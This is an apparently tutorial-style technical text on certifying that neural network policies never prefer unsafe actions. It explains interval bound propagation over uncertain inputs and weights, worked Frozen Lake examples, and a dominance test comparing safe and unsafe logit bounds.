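# Proving that a neural network policy never prefers an unsafe action: logit bounds and worst-case action probabilities

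## Policies, logits and what a safety certificate claims

A neural network policy is a neural network that chooses actions. Its input describes the current state, such as a robot's distance readings or a position on a game board, and its output is one score for each available action. Engineers have used such policies to play games, control robots and drive cars. They usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many trial runs to increase the agent's reward. Verification is the attempt to prove that the trained network avoids a particular dangerous action, which high reward in training does not prove.

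One family of verification methods computes, for each action, an interval that provably contains its score. These are usually found by interval bound propagation, which passes intervals through the network one layer at a time. The method then checks that some safe action's lower bound is higher than every unsafe action's upper bound.

### From scores to actions

Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a toy environment for reinforcement learning, is small enough to work through by hand. An agent starts in the top left corner of a four-by-four grid of ice, moves left, down, right or up, and has to reach the bottom right corner without falling into one of four holes. The cells are numbered 0 to 15, row by row. Cell 9, in the third row and second column, has a hole directly above it and ice on its other three sides.

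Suppose that in cell 9 a policy network returns 1.0 for left, 2.0 for down, 2.5 for right and 0.5 for up (numbers invented for illustration). These raw scores are the logits. To turn them into probabilities, the softmax function exponentiates each one and divides by the sum. Writing $z_a(s)$ for the logit of action $a$ in state $s$,

$$\pi(a \mid s;\tau) = \frac{e^{z_a(s)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{z_{a'}(s)/\tau}}, \qquad \tau > 0.$$

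The number $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the four moves have probabilities of about 11%, 31%, 51% and 7%. At $\tau = 0.25$ most of the probability goes to the top action, with 88% for right and 0.03% for up. At $\tau = 10$ the distribution is nearly flat, and up gets 23%. The ranking of the actions is the same at every temperature because dividing by a positive number and exponentiating both preserve order.

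Under greedy deployment, the agent always takes the action with the highest logit, so it moves right from cell 9 every time, whatever the temperature. Under sampled deployment, it draws an action at random from the softmax probabilities. At $\tau = 1$, the sampling agent steps into the hole on about 7% of its visits to the cell, so the chance that it does so at least once in ten visits is roughly a half. Softmax gives every action a positive probability because an exponential is never zero. A certificate therefore cannot guarantee that a sampled softmax policy never takes an unsafe action, only put an upper limit on how often it does.

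Agents need randomness during training so that they try different actions, but they often act deterministically once deployed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes softmax training followed by greedy deployment as a common setting, both in deep reinforcement learning and in the later training stages of language models, and fixes a rule for breaking ties. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, the guide for the widely used software library Stable-Baselines3, notes that algorithms such as PPO and A2C produce random policies by default and advises users to also try the deterministic setting, which frequently performs better.

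The choice between the two rules sometimes hardly affects performance. In the scheduling experiments of *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026), both rules gave schedules of similar length, partly because enough training makes one action so dominant that sampling almost always picks it. The rare exceptions have little effect on average schedule length, but a single one can send an agent into a hole in the ice. *Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* (2026) bounds the expected cost of a decision-making agent under each rule, and the bound for sampling has an extra term, dependent on the temperature, that accounts for drawing inferior actions.

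### Unsafe actions and the property to prove

A proof of safety needs a definition of unsafe. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, a method for certifying a region of weights within which engineers can safely update a policy, start from a set $S_u$ of unsafe states (here the holes) and define an unsafe-action label:

$$U(s,a) = 1 \iff P(s' \in S_u \mid s,a) > 0.$$

An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. The safe action set $\mathcal{A}^{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains the available actions with $U(s,a)=0$. A state is safety-critical if at least one of its available actions has $U(s,a)=1$, and $S_{sc}$ denotes the set of these states.

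If the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, only up is unsafe in cell 9. By default, however, the lake is slippery, and the agent moves in the chosen direction or either perpendicular direction, each with probability one third. Left and right can then also end in the hole above, so down is the only safe action. The example network prefers right, so it is safe in this cell without slipping and unsafe with it, even though its weights are the same. Safety here depends on the label as well as the network, so a proof that uses a wrong label is worthless.

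Anisimov and colleagues argue that engineers can often label state-action pairs as forbidden without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Their example is a rule that forbids moving toward an adjacent hole. On the non-slippery map, the agent can move from eleven cells, and this rule makes eight of them safety-critical. The other three, including the start, have no adjacent hole and need no check.

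The property to prove is then that in every safety-critical state the top-scoring action is a safe one:

$$\forall s \in S_{sc}: \quad \arg\max_{a} z_a(s) \in \mathcal{A}^{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The statement applies to greedy deployment, which Anisimov and colleagues assume explicitly, partly to avoid analysing sampling. They also assume that no two actions tie for the maximum and that every safety-critical state has at least one safe action. The last assumption can fail in ordinary states. On the slippery lake, for example, cell 6 has holes to its left and right, so all four moves can end in a hole and no policy can satisfy the property there. An agent can also satisfy the property without doing anything useful, for example by moving back and forth between two cells of ice forever.

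### Why testing does not settle the matter

Testing can prove whether one fixed network ever prefers an unsafe action on the four-by-four lake, because it only requires running the network on the eight safety-critical cells and checking which action scores highest in each. This doesn't work when there are too many cases to list.

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) studied such a case in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*. Their robot's policy network had nine inputs: seven laser distance readings, the angle to the target and the distance to it. Its three actions were forward, left and right. Testing ten values per input would require a billion combinations and still miss every value in between. The researchers trained 780 of these networks with three algorithms and kept only those that reached the target in at least 96% of training runs. They then gave each one to Marabou,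 a solver that either finds an input on which a network breaks a stated rule or proves that no such input exists. The rule, equivalent to the property above, was that the network must not choose forward when an obstacle is close ahead and the robot can turn in a free direction.

Of the 780 networks, 752 broke at least one of the three versions of this rule (obstacle straight ahead, slightly left, slightly right). A violation means that at least one sensor reading makes the network break the rule, and the training results suggest that many of these readings were rare. Trials on a physical robot nevertheless confirmed that the flaws were not artefacts of the solver. Amir and colleagues also searched for bad inputs by following the network's gradients, which takes less computation. This search found 1,421 violations, compared with the solver's 2,126, and failing to find a violation this way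 does not show that none exists. Testing in simulation has a similar weakness. According to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), its conclusions depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent and cover the real ones.

A proof has to treat all the inputs together. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, the standard survey of the technique, write the general problem as

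$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y},$$

where $f$ is the network, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of inputs under consideration and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of permitted outputs. For a policy, $\mathcal{Y}$ contains every logit vector whose largest entry belongs to a safe action. A verifier can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown".

A safety test is sound if it never passes an unsafe policy, and complete if it never fails a safe one. *FAME* (2026), a work on explaining network decisions, describes these properties as no false positives and no false negatives, and it explains why interval methods are sound but not complete. The computed interval always contains the true values, so whatever holds for the whole interval holds for the network. But the interval may be wider than necessary. Suppose that in cell 9 the true logit for right stays above 2 and the true logit for up stays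 below 1, but the computed lower bound for right is 0.8 and the computed upper bound for up is 1.2. The intervals overlap, so the test gives no verdict on this safe policy unless the lower bound for left or down exceeds 1.2.

People accept incomplete methods because exact verification of networks built from ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) is NP-hard, and the known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. A safety certificate must be sound, while a missing verdict only means more work.

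Even a sound proof usually applies to an idealised network computed in exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed program rounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that idealised models hide number formats and numerical optimisations, and that one has to reason about the software itself to know whether small errors can grow into larger faults. A wide gap between the safe and unsafe logits leaves room for rounding, but a gap of one ten-millionth is too small in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

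### A set of inputs or a set of weights

The logit $z_a(x;\theta)$ of action $a$ depends on the input $x$ and the network's weights $\theta$. A certificate can cover changes to either one while the other stays fixed, and the two kinds of certificate guarantee different things.

For the robot, the natural question is whether a network with fixed weights chooses a safe action for every input in a set $\mathcal{X}$. The set might contain all the readings a noisy sensor could return in one situation, or a block of neighbouring states. Each action must be either safe for every input in the set or unsafe for every input in it; otherwise the set has to be split.

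Now fix the inputs to a list of safety-critical states and let the weights range over a region $\Theta$. The question becomes whether every network in that region chooses safely in the listed states:

$$\forall \theta' \in \Theta,\ \forall s \in S_{sc}: \quad \arg\max_a z_a(s;\theta') \in \mathcal{A}^{\text{safe}}(s).$$

This suits the frozen lake, where positions are exact but somebody may want to retrain the agent for a lake with different holes while keeping it safe on the old one. If the retrained weights stay inside $\Theta$, the certificate still holds without another check. Such a certified weight region is called a "Rashomon set" or a "locally invariant domain" in the literature. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists other reasons weights may change: bit flips in memory, radiation, the variability of analog chips, and rounding to fewer bits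 after training.

The interval computation is much the same whether the proof covers a set of inputs or a set of weights. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the weight case, in which a fixed input is passed through the network while each layer's weights are treated as intervals. The resulting bounds hold for every network whose weights lie in those intervals. The two certificates are not interchangeable, because a proof over inputs stops applying after a single training step, while a proof over weights covers only the inputs on its list and not a noisy reading that falls between them.

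Certifying against weight changes is also a different mathematical problem from certifying against input changes, or in Wurm's phrase, "not the input-space problem with a larger box". Two layers with one weight each and no nonlinearity give the output $w_2 w_1 x$. If only $x$ is unknown, the output is linear in $x$, and questions about it reduce to linear programming, which computers solve quickly. If the weights are unknown, the output contains the product $w_2 w_1$, and linear methods no longer apply. Wurm proves that deciding whether some choice of weights within given tolerances produces an unsafe output is, in general, as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and that tighter tolerances do not make it easier. Today's exact solvers rely on the weights being constants, so they cannot treat the weights as further unknowns. Interval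 arithmetic still works, but it is incomplete, so it can fail to certify a network that is safe.

The hardness proof relies on one stored weight being used in two places, as in convolutional layers. Wurm leaves the question open for fully connected networks, where each weight has its own interval and is used once. Most small policy networks are fully connected, so the theorem suggests that the problem may be hard for them but does not prove it.

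### Where the property sits among kinds of verification

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies methods by how far ahead in time they check, whether their results are formal or probabilistic, and how strong their guarantees are. A guarantee may be sound, both sound and complete, or hold with a stated probability.

Step-wise verification checks whether the policy can pick an unsafe action in a given state or anywhere in a neighbourhood of it. It leaves out the environment, apart from whatever the label encodes. Multi-step verification checks whether any sequence of states and actions can end in an unsafe state. This requires a model of how the environment responds, and the computation needed grows quickly with the length of the run. Marzari and colleagues call step-wise methods the most mature class of tools, but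 warn that small errors may still accumulate and lead to harm even when a policy is robust at every single step. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) had already found that most work on verifying networks looked at single calls, as in image classification, and did not consider sequences of decisions.

The property of this section, that the top-scoring action is safe in every safety-critical state, is a step-wise one. Interval methods prove it formally and soundly, without completeness. (Anyone who reads the two surveys side by side should know that the $\mathcal{Y}$ of Liu and colleagues holds the permitted outputs and that of Marzari and colleagues the forbidden ones.)

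The survey uses "probabilistic" to describe methods that estimate how likely a violation is, or that give a guarantee holding only with some confidence, often so that they can handle larger networks. The word does not refer to policies that act at random. If the logit intervals show that a sampled policy steps into the hole from cell 9 with probability at most 2%, for every set of weights in a region, that is a formal result, because the 2% limit holds with certainty even though the policy picks its actions at random.

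## Computing intervals that contain every possible logit

A neural network computes its logits in many simple steps, each a weighted sum or a fixed function such as ReLU. Because these steps interact, the exact range of a logit over a set of inputs is hard to find. Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids this difficulty by bounding each step's result in turn. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gave the formulas that later papers repeat.

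### One layer at a time

Take a fully connected network with $K$ layers and input $h_0 = x$. Layer $k$ computes

$$u_k = W_k h_{k-1} + b_k, \qquad h_k = \sigma(u_k),$$

where $W_k$ is a matrix of weights, $b_k$ a vector of constants called biases, and $\sigma$ the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The last layer has no activation function, so the logits are $z = u_K$.

Suppose the values entering a layer lie in a box, meaning that each entry $h_j$ has a lower bound $\underline{h}_j$ and an upper bound $\overline{h}_j$. The box has a centre and a radius:

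$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\overline{h} + \underline{h}), \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}(\overline{h} - \underline{h}).$$

Every point of the box is $\mu + d$ for some $d$ with $|d_j| \le r_j$. The linear part of the layer turns this point into a vector whose $i$-th entry is

$$(W\mu + b)_i + \sum_j W_{ij} d_j.$$

The sum is largest when every $d_j$ has its full size $r_j$ and the same sign as $W_{ij}$, and its value is then $\sum_j |W_{ij}| r_j$. Flipping all the signs gives the smallest value. The new box therefore has

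$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. An uncertain input widens the output whether its weight is positive or negative, which is why the formula needs absolute values. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each uncertain by 0.1, then $x_1 - x_2$ is uncertain by 0.2. Without the absolute values, the radius would come out as $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$, as if the difference were known exactly. (Anyone who looks the formula up in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) will find $|W|\epsilon$ described as the edge length of the new box. It is half the edge length, because $\epsilon$ there is the distance from the centre to a side.)

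The activation function is easier. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the smallest output comes from the smallest input and the largest from the largest:

$$\underline{h} = \sigma(\underline{u}), \qquad \overline{h} = \sigma(\overline{u}).$$

ReLU turns the interval $[-0.3, 0.5]$ into $[0, 0.5]$, leaves $[0.8, 1.2]$ unchanged, and shrinks $[-0.7, -0.1]$ to the single point 0. Applying the function to both endpoints also works for tanh and the sigmoid function. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, which is about changing a network's weights without losing certified behaviour, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) consider the restriction to monotone activation functions mild because most common ones are monotone.

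Some popular activation functions are not monotonic. SiLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, dips below zero and then rises. On the interval $[-3, 0]$, its endpoint values are about $-0.14$ and 0, but its minimum is about $-0.28$. A verifier that evaluated only the endpoints would return an interval that misses some real outputs, and every later interval would be unreliable. A verifier can avoid this by also including the minimum value whenever the minimum occurs inside the input interval.

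### Why the interval contains every reachable logit

We can prove by induction over the layers that, for every input $x$ in the starting box, the true vector $h_k$ lies in the box computed for layer $k$.

For $k = 0$ this holds by assumption, since $h_0$ is the input itself. Now suppose it holds for layer $k-1$, and pick any input in the starting box. Its vector $h_{k-1}$ lies in the box for layer $k-1$. The bounds from the centre-and-radius formula hold for every point in that box, so they hold for the true $u_k$. The activation function preserves order, so $\underline{u}_k \le u_k \le \overline{u}_k$ implies $\sigma(\underline{u}_k) \le h_k \le \sigma(\overline{u}_k)$, which is the claim for layer $k$. At the last layer, the linear step alone bounds the logits between $\underline{u}_K$ and $\overline{u}_K$.

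The argument holds for any weights. It proves that the box contains every vector an input can produce, but the box usually contains other vectors too.

Even when the formulas for the bounds are proved correct, the program that computes them may contain mistakes. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), which applies IBP to recurrent and state-space models (networks that read a text piece by piece), compared its certified bounds with the network's actual behaviour at random points of the box, at its corners and at a corner chosen by following the gradient. No sampled input produced a value below a certified bound. This check cannot prove the program correct, but a single failure would have exposed a bug. For the proof to hold on a computer, the program must also round lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

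### A two-layer network by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden units and two logits:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad z_1 = h_1 + h_2, \quad z_2 = h_1 - h_2.$$

Both layers have the weight matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$, and all biases are zero. Suppose a sensor reports the input $(1, 0)$ with an error of up to 0.1 in each entry, so $x_1$ lies in $[0.9, 1.1]$ and $x_2$ in $[-0.1, 0.1]$.

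In the first layer, the centre $(1, 0)$ becomes $(1, 1)$, and the radius of each hidden unit is $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. Both hidden units therefore get the interval $[0.8, 1.2]$, which ReLU does not change. In the second layer, the centre $(1, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0)$, and each radius is $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 0.2 | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |
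| $h_2$ | 1 | 0.2 | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| $z_1$ | 2 | 0.4 | [1.6, 2.4] | [1.8, 2.2] |
| $z_2$ | 0 | 0.4 | [−0.4, 0.4] | [−0.2, 0.2] |

The true ranges are easy to find here. Both sums stay positive, so ReLU does nothing, and

$$z_1 = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1, \qquad z_2 = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2.$$

The intervals for the hidden units are exact, but those for the logits are twice as wide as they should be. To reach $z_1 = 2.4$, both hidden units would have to equal 1.2 at once. But $h_1$ equals 1.2 only when $x_1 = 1.1$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, and with those inputs $h_2$ is 1.0 and $z_1$ is 2.2. Raising $x_2$ increases $h_1$ and decreases $h_2$. IBP keeps a separate interval for each hidden unit and doesn't track that both depend on the same inputs, so the logit intervals include values from combinations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ that cannot occur.

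A plot of $h_1$ against $h_2$ for all inputs in the starting box shows the same thing. The points fill a square standing on one corner, with corners at $(1.2, 1.0)$, $(1.0, 1.2)$, $(0.8, 1.0)$ and $(1.0, 0.8)$. IBP can only store upright boxes, so it replaces the tilted square with the smallest upright box that contains it, which has twice the area. The point $(1.2, 1.2)$, which would give $z_1 = 2.4$, lies in the added area. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this "wrapping effect", a known problem of interval arithmetic, with a square turned by 45 degrees, whose enclosing box has sides $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. In the worked network this happens once per layer, so the logit intervals are exactly $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 2$ times as wide as they should be. In deeper networks the excess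 width usually keeps growing.

If the sensor error is up to $\epsilon$ instead of 0.1, the IBP intervals are $2 \pm 4\epsilon$ and $\pm 4\epsilon$, which meet at $\epsilon = 0.25$. The first logit actually stays above the second for every error below 0.5, so the slack in the intervals limits IBP to proving the ranking for only half of the sensor error that the network tolerates.

### When the weights vary instead

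Now the input is fixed at $(1, 0)$, the biases are still zero, and each weight can differ from its original value by up to 0.1. Inputs on the frozen lake are also exact, because Anisimov and colleagues encode the agent's position as a vector with a 1 for the occupied cell and 0 for all the others.

In the first layer, each weight multiplies a known number. The weights on $x_2$ drop out because $x_2 = 0$, and each hidden unit equals its weight on $x_1$, so it lies in $[0.9, 1.1]$. In the second layer, an uncertain weight multiplies an uncertain hidden value, and this kind of product rules out linear methods.

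The exact rule for multiplying two intervals is to try all four pairs of endpoints:

$$[a, b] \cdot [c, d] = [\min(ac, ad, bc, bd),\ \max(ac, ad, bc, bd)].$$

Four products are enough because the product is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, so its extreme values occur at the endpoints of the intervals. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule for every weight in the network. Here, $[0.9, 1.1] \cdot [0.9, 1.1] = [0.81, 1.21]$. The first logit is the sum of two such products, so it lies in $[1.62, 2.42]$. The second is the difference of two, so it lies in $[-0.40, 0.40]$.

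Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead use a centre-and-radius rule that Rump published in 1999. Let $A$ be a matrix of weights and $B$ a matrix (or vector) of incoming values, with centres $A_\mu, B_\mu$ and radii $A_r, B_r$. Any particular pair can be written as $A = A_\mu + \Delta_A$ and $B = B_\mu + \Delta_B$, where no entry of $\Delta_A$ or $\Delta_B$ exceeds the corresponding radius in size. Multiplying out gives

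$$AB = A_\mu B_\mu + A_\mu \Delta_B + \Delta_A B_\mu + \Delta_A \Delta_B,$$

and bounding the last three terms separately gives an interval with

$$\text{centre } A_\mu B_\mu, \qquad \text{radius } |A_\mu| B_r + A_r |B_\mu| + A_r B_r.$$

If the weights are fixed, $A_r = 0$ and only $|A_\mu| B_r$ remains, which is the formula for uncertain inputs. If the input is fixed, $B_r = 0$ and only $A_r |B_\mu|$ remains, as in the first layer above. The induction proof still works, except that the claim now covers every input in the box together with every choice of weights in their intervals.

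For the worked network, each product has centre 1 and radius $0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21$, so Rump's rule gives $[0.79, 1.21]$. The first logit lies in $[1.58, 2.42]$ and the second in $[-0.42, 0.42]$. Both intervals are valid but slightly wider than the exact ones. The true product interval $[0.81, 1.21]$ is centred at 1.01, but Rump's rule centres its interval at 1, so an interval that reaches 1.21 must also extend down to 0.79.

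The loss is larger when an interval touches zero, as hidden values often do after ReLU. Multiplying a weight in $[0.9, 1.1]$ by a hidden value in $[0, 2]$ gives $[0, 2.2]$ exactly, but $[-0.2, 2.2]$ by Rump's rule. Rump's rule is faster because it uses only ordinary matrix products, which graphics processors compute efficiently, whereas the exact rule has to compare four candidate products for every weight.

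The interval $[1.62, 2.42]$ is exact, because setting all the weights that affect the logit to 0.9 gives 1.62 and setting them to 1.1 gives 2.42. The wrapping effect disappears here because the input is fixed and the two hidden units share no weights, so they can vary independently. The same is true of any fully connected network with one hidden layer, a known input and a separate interval for each weight. It is no longer true with a second hidden layer, because the units in that layer all depend on the same units in the first.

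Even here, the two logits cannot take their worst values together, because $z_1 = 1.62$ requires both hidden units to be at 0.9, while $z_2 = 0.40$ requires the first one to be at 1.1. Each interval is exact on its own, but the box they form contains impossible pairs.

Inputs and weights can also vary at the same time. If the sensor error is again 0.1 and the weights still range over their intervals, each hidden unit lies in $[0.70, 1.32]$, and the exact rule gives about $[1.26, 2.90]$ for the first logit and $[-0.82, 0.82]$ for the second.

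### What the computation costs

With fixed weights, a linear layer needs two matrix products, one for the centre and one for the radius. Working directly with lower and upper bounds would take four, because positive and negative weights need separate treatment. The activation function is simpler to apply to the bounds, so programs switch between the two descriptions. Gowal and colleagues put the total computation at about two forward passes through the network.

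Interval weights require more computation. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that they double the number of additions and quadruple the number of multiplications, and *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) also gives four as the maximum factor. The increase is negligible for the policies in question. The Frozen Lake policy network of Anisimov and colleagues has two hidden layers of 64 units and roughly 5,500 weights. Bounding its logits takes about 22,000 multiplications per state, or fewer than 200,000 for all eight safety-critical states of the non-slippery map.

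The bounds are computed from sums, products and activation functions, so they also have gradients. A training algorithm can use these gradients to adjust the weights and improve the bounds, and IBP first became popular through this kind of training.

### From image classifiers to policies

Gowal and colleagues wanted image classifiers that nobody could fool by changing each pixel slightly. Testing can miss such changes. In one of their examples, a gradient-based search with 200 steps and ten restarts found no small change that made a network misclassify a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search found one that caused it to be classified as a two. Researchers already knew about interval arithmetic but mostly considered it too crude for this purpose. Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to compute worst-case logits, included these logits in the training loss, and slowly increased the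 permitted pixel change from zero during training.

Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) lowered the verified error, the share of test images for which a solver could not prove that the classification is both correct and stable. On handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, it fell from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with changes of up to 8/255, it fell from 78.22% to 67.96%, so about two thirds of the images still had no certificate. The interval arithmetic was as crude as before, but the error fell because training had found weights for which these simple bounds are tight. Training a policy only for reward does not favour such weights, so good results for IBP-trained classifiers are weak evidence that IBP will work well on that policy.

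Such training was difficult. When Morawiecki and colleagues reran it on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 4/255, the ordinary error dropped quickly to about 20%, but the verified error stayed at 100% for more than a hundred passes through the data. They then added a penalty on the size of the box at every layer. With changes of up to 8/255, their verified error after a hundred passes was more than 20 percentage points lower than the original method's.

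Networks also adapt to the bound used in training. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* tested text classifiers trained with IBP. For two training runs of Mamba, a state-space model, plain IBP certified 46% and 51%. CROWN-IBP, a more elaborate method based on linear bounds, certified only 9% each time.

Intervals for the weights came into use through Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. Wicker and colleagues asked how likely a network drawn from this distribution is to behave safely on a whole region of inputs. Their algorithm draws a set of weights, puts a box around it, and runs IBP on the input region and the weight box together. It keeps the box if every output within the resulting bounds is safe. After many draws, it merges overlapping boxes and adds up their probabilities, which gives a guaranteed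 lower bound on the probability of safety.

One of their tests uses a network that is close to a policy. It has 512 hidden units, reads the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores nine possible advisories, such as "descend" or "climb". IBP took 136 seconds to prove a probability of at least 0.974 that "descend" scores highest throughout a given set of situations. Linear bounds raised this only slightly, to 0.980, and took 723 seconds, about five times as long.

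In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues extend weight boxes to policies that control a system, using a constraint solver instead of IBP. They place an interval of the same width around the mean of every weight, prove that all policies in the resulting box are safe, and have the agent discard any weights it samples from outside the box.

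Other researchers used weight intervals to study rounding, explanations and continual learning, in which a network learns new tasks without losing old ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that the learning-rate setting of InterContiNet, a continual-learning method from 2022, ranges from 1,000 down to $10^{-20}$, and they see this as a symptom of loose bounds. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes intervals that contain all the weights a training run could produce, for example if somebody tampered with part of the data. In 2026, Anisimov and colleagues applied IBP over weight intervals to the logits of Frozen Lake policies.

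Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) apply input intervals to a decision-making agent in *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*. They train a radio receiver to avoid jamming by choosing a channel, a transmission power and a signal type. Its networks estimate the future reward of each action, called the action value, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. The interval computation is the same as for logits. The receiver measures the jamming power with a bounded error, and IBP turns this error into an interval for each action value. Training adds a penalty whenever another action's upper bound exceeds the best action's lower bound. In simulation, the agent's performance was completely stable as long as the error stayed within the assumed limit.

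Their networks also pass the action values through a function that pulls them toward the centre $c$ of their interval, mapping a value at distance $d$ from the centre to $c + d\,e^{-0.005|d|}$. This function is not monotonic, because it increases only up to $d = 200$ and then decreases. Transforming the endpoints alone is therefore sound only for intervals that extend no more than 200 to either side of the centre. If an interval extends 500 to either side, for example, its endpoints land about 41 from the centre, but a value at distance 200 lands about 74 away, outside the transformed endpoints.

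## Testing whether a safe action beats every unsafe one

Once every logit in a state has an interval, proving that the policy acts safely there takes a single comparison. Write $[\underline{z}_a, \overline{z}_a]$ for the interval of action $a$, and $\mathcal{A}^{\text{unsafe}}(s)$ for the available actions that the label marks as unsafe. The dominance test passes if some safe action's lower bound exceeds the upper bound of every unsafe action:

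$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}^{\text{safe}}(s)} \underline{z}_a \;>\; \max_{c \in \mathcal{A}^{\text{unsafe}}(s)} \overline{z}_c.$$

Anisimov and colleagues plot the logit intervals of their Frozen Lake policies for each cell to show that this condition holds throughout a certified weight region.

Suppose a state has two safe and two unsafe actions with the following intervals (again invented):

| Action | Label | Lower bound | Upper bound |
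|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| B | safe | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | unsafe | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| D | unsafe | −2.0 | 1.2 |

The highest safe lower bound is 2.0 and the highest unsafe upper bound is 1.2, so the test passes with a margin of 0.8. Every interval could grow by just under 0.4 at each end and the test would still pass. B's interval overlaps D's, but this does no harm, because A outscores D whatever B does. If a change in the environment made A unsafe, B would have to beat A's upper bound of 3.0, and the test would fail on exactly the same intervals. (The four intervals also limit how often a sampling agent picks C or D, but that takes a separate calculation.)

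### Why a pass is a proof

Let $a^*$ be the safe action with the highest lower bound, and let $z$ be any logit vector that the network can produce. The intervals contain the true logits, so if the test passes, every unsafe action $c$ satisfies

$$z_{a^*} \;\ge\; \underline{z}_{a^*} \;>\; \overline{z}_c \;\ge\; z_c.$$

Therefore, no unsafe action can have the highest logit, so a greedy agent takes a safe one. That action may not be $a^*$, because another safe action may have a higher logit for some inputs.

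The proof uses nothing about the network except that its logits lie in the intervals, so it covers uncertain inputs and uncertain weights alike.

### Why the comparison itself loses nothing

The test is also exact for a box of logits: it passes if and only if every vector in the box ranks some safe action strictly above all the unsafe ones. The argument above proves one direction. For the other, suppose the test fails. Then some unsafe action $c^*$ has an upper bound at least as high as every safe lower bound. Build the vector $w$ that puts each safe action at its lower bound and each unsafe action at its upper bound:

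$$w_a = \underline{z}_a \ \text{ if } a \text{ is safe}, \qquad w_a = \overline{z}_a \ \text{ if } a \text{ is unsafe}.$$

Each entry of $w$ is an endpoint of its own interval, so $w$ lies in the box. In this vector, $c^*$ scores at least as high as every safe action, so no safe action has the strictly highest score.

This $w$ is the worst-case logit vector, which is $(2.0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.2)$ for the four actions above. It is the worst case for every comparison at once because the logits in a box can vary independently. Gowal and colleagues used the same construction for image classifiers, with the correct class as the only safe action. Their vector gives each wrong class the largest lead over the correct one that the box permits.

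So no other way of comparing the same intervals could certify more policies. When the test fails on a safe policy, it fails because a box replaced the set of logit vectors that the network can produce. The box's intervals may be too wide, as in the two-layer network worked by hand earlier. But the test can also fail when every interval is exact, because the box includes combinations of logits that never occur together.

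### Ties

The inequality has to be strict. If the best safe lower bound and the highest unsafe upper bound are both 1.2, the two actions may tie, and the agent's choice then depends on how its program breaks ties. Many programs take the first action in the list, and Frozen Lake lists its moves as left, down, right and up. In cell 9 without slipping, only up leads into a hole, so this rule always picks a safe move in a tie. In cell 13, which has a hole on its left, a tie between left and down would send the agent into the hole.

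The strict test does not need Anisimov and colleagues' assumption that ties never occur, because only safe actions can share first place in a policy that passes. Gowal and colleagues use a non-strict inequality, so an image on which two classes tie still satisfies their requirement. If a safety test used the same inequality, a policy could pass even when an unsafe action tied with the best safe one, and the agent's choice between them would depend on the order in which the actions are listed.

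### A constant gap that separate intervals miss

Suppose a policy has a single input $x$ between −2 and 2, one safe action with logit $x+1$ and one unsafe action with logit $x$. The safe logit is always exactly 1 higher. The exact intervals are $[-1, 3]$ for the safe logit and $[-2, 2]$ for the unsafe one, so the test fails because the safe lower bound, −1, is below the unsafe upper bound, 2. The worst-case vector $(-1, 2)$ can't occur, since $x$ would have to be −2 and 2 at the same time.

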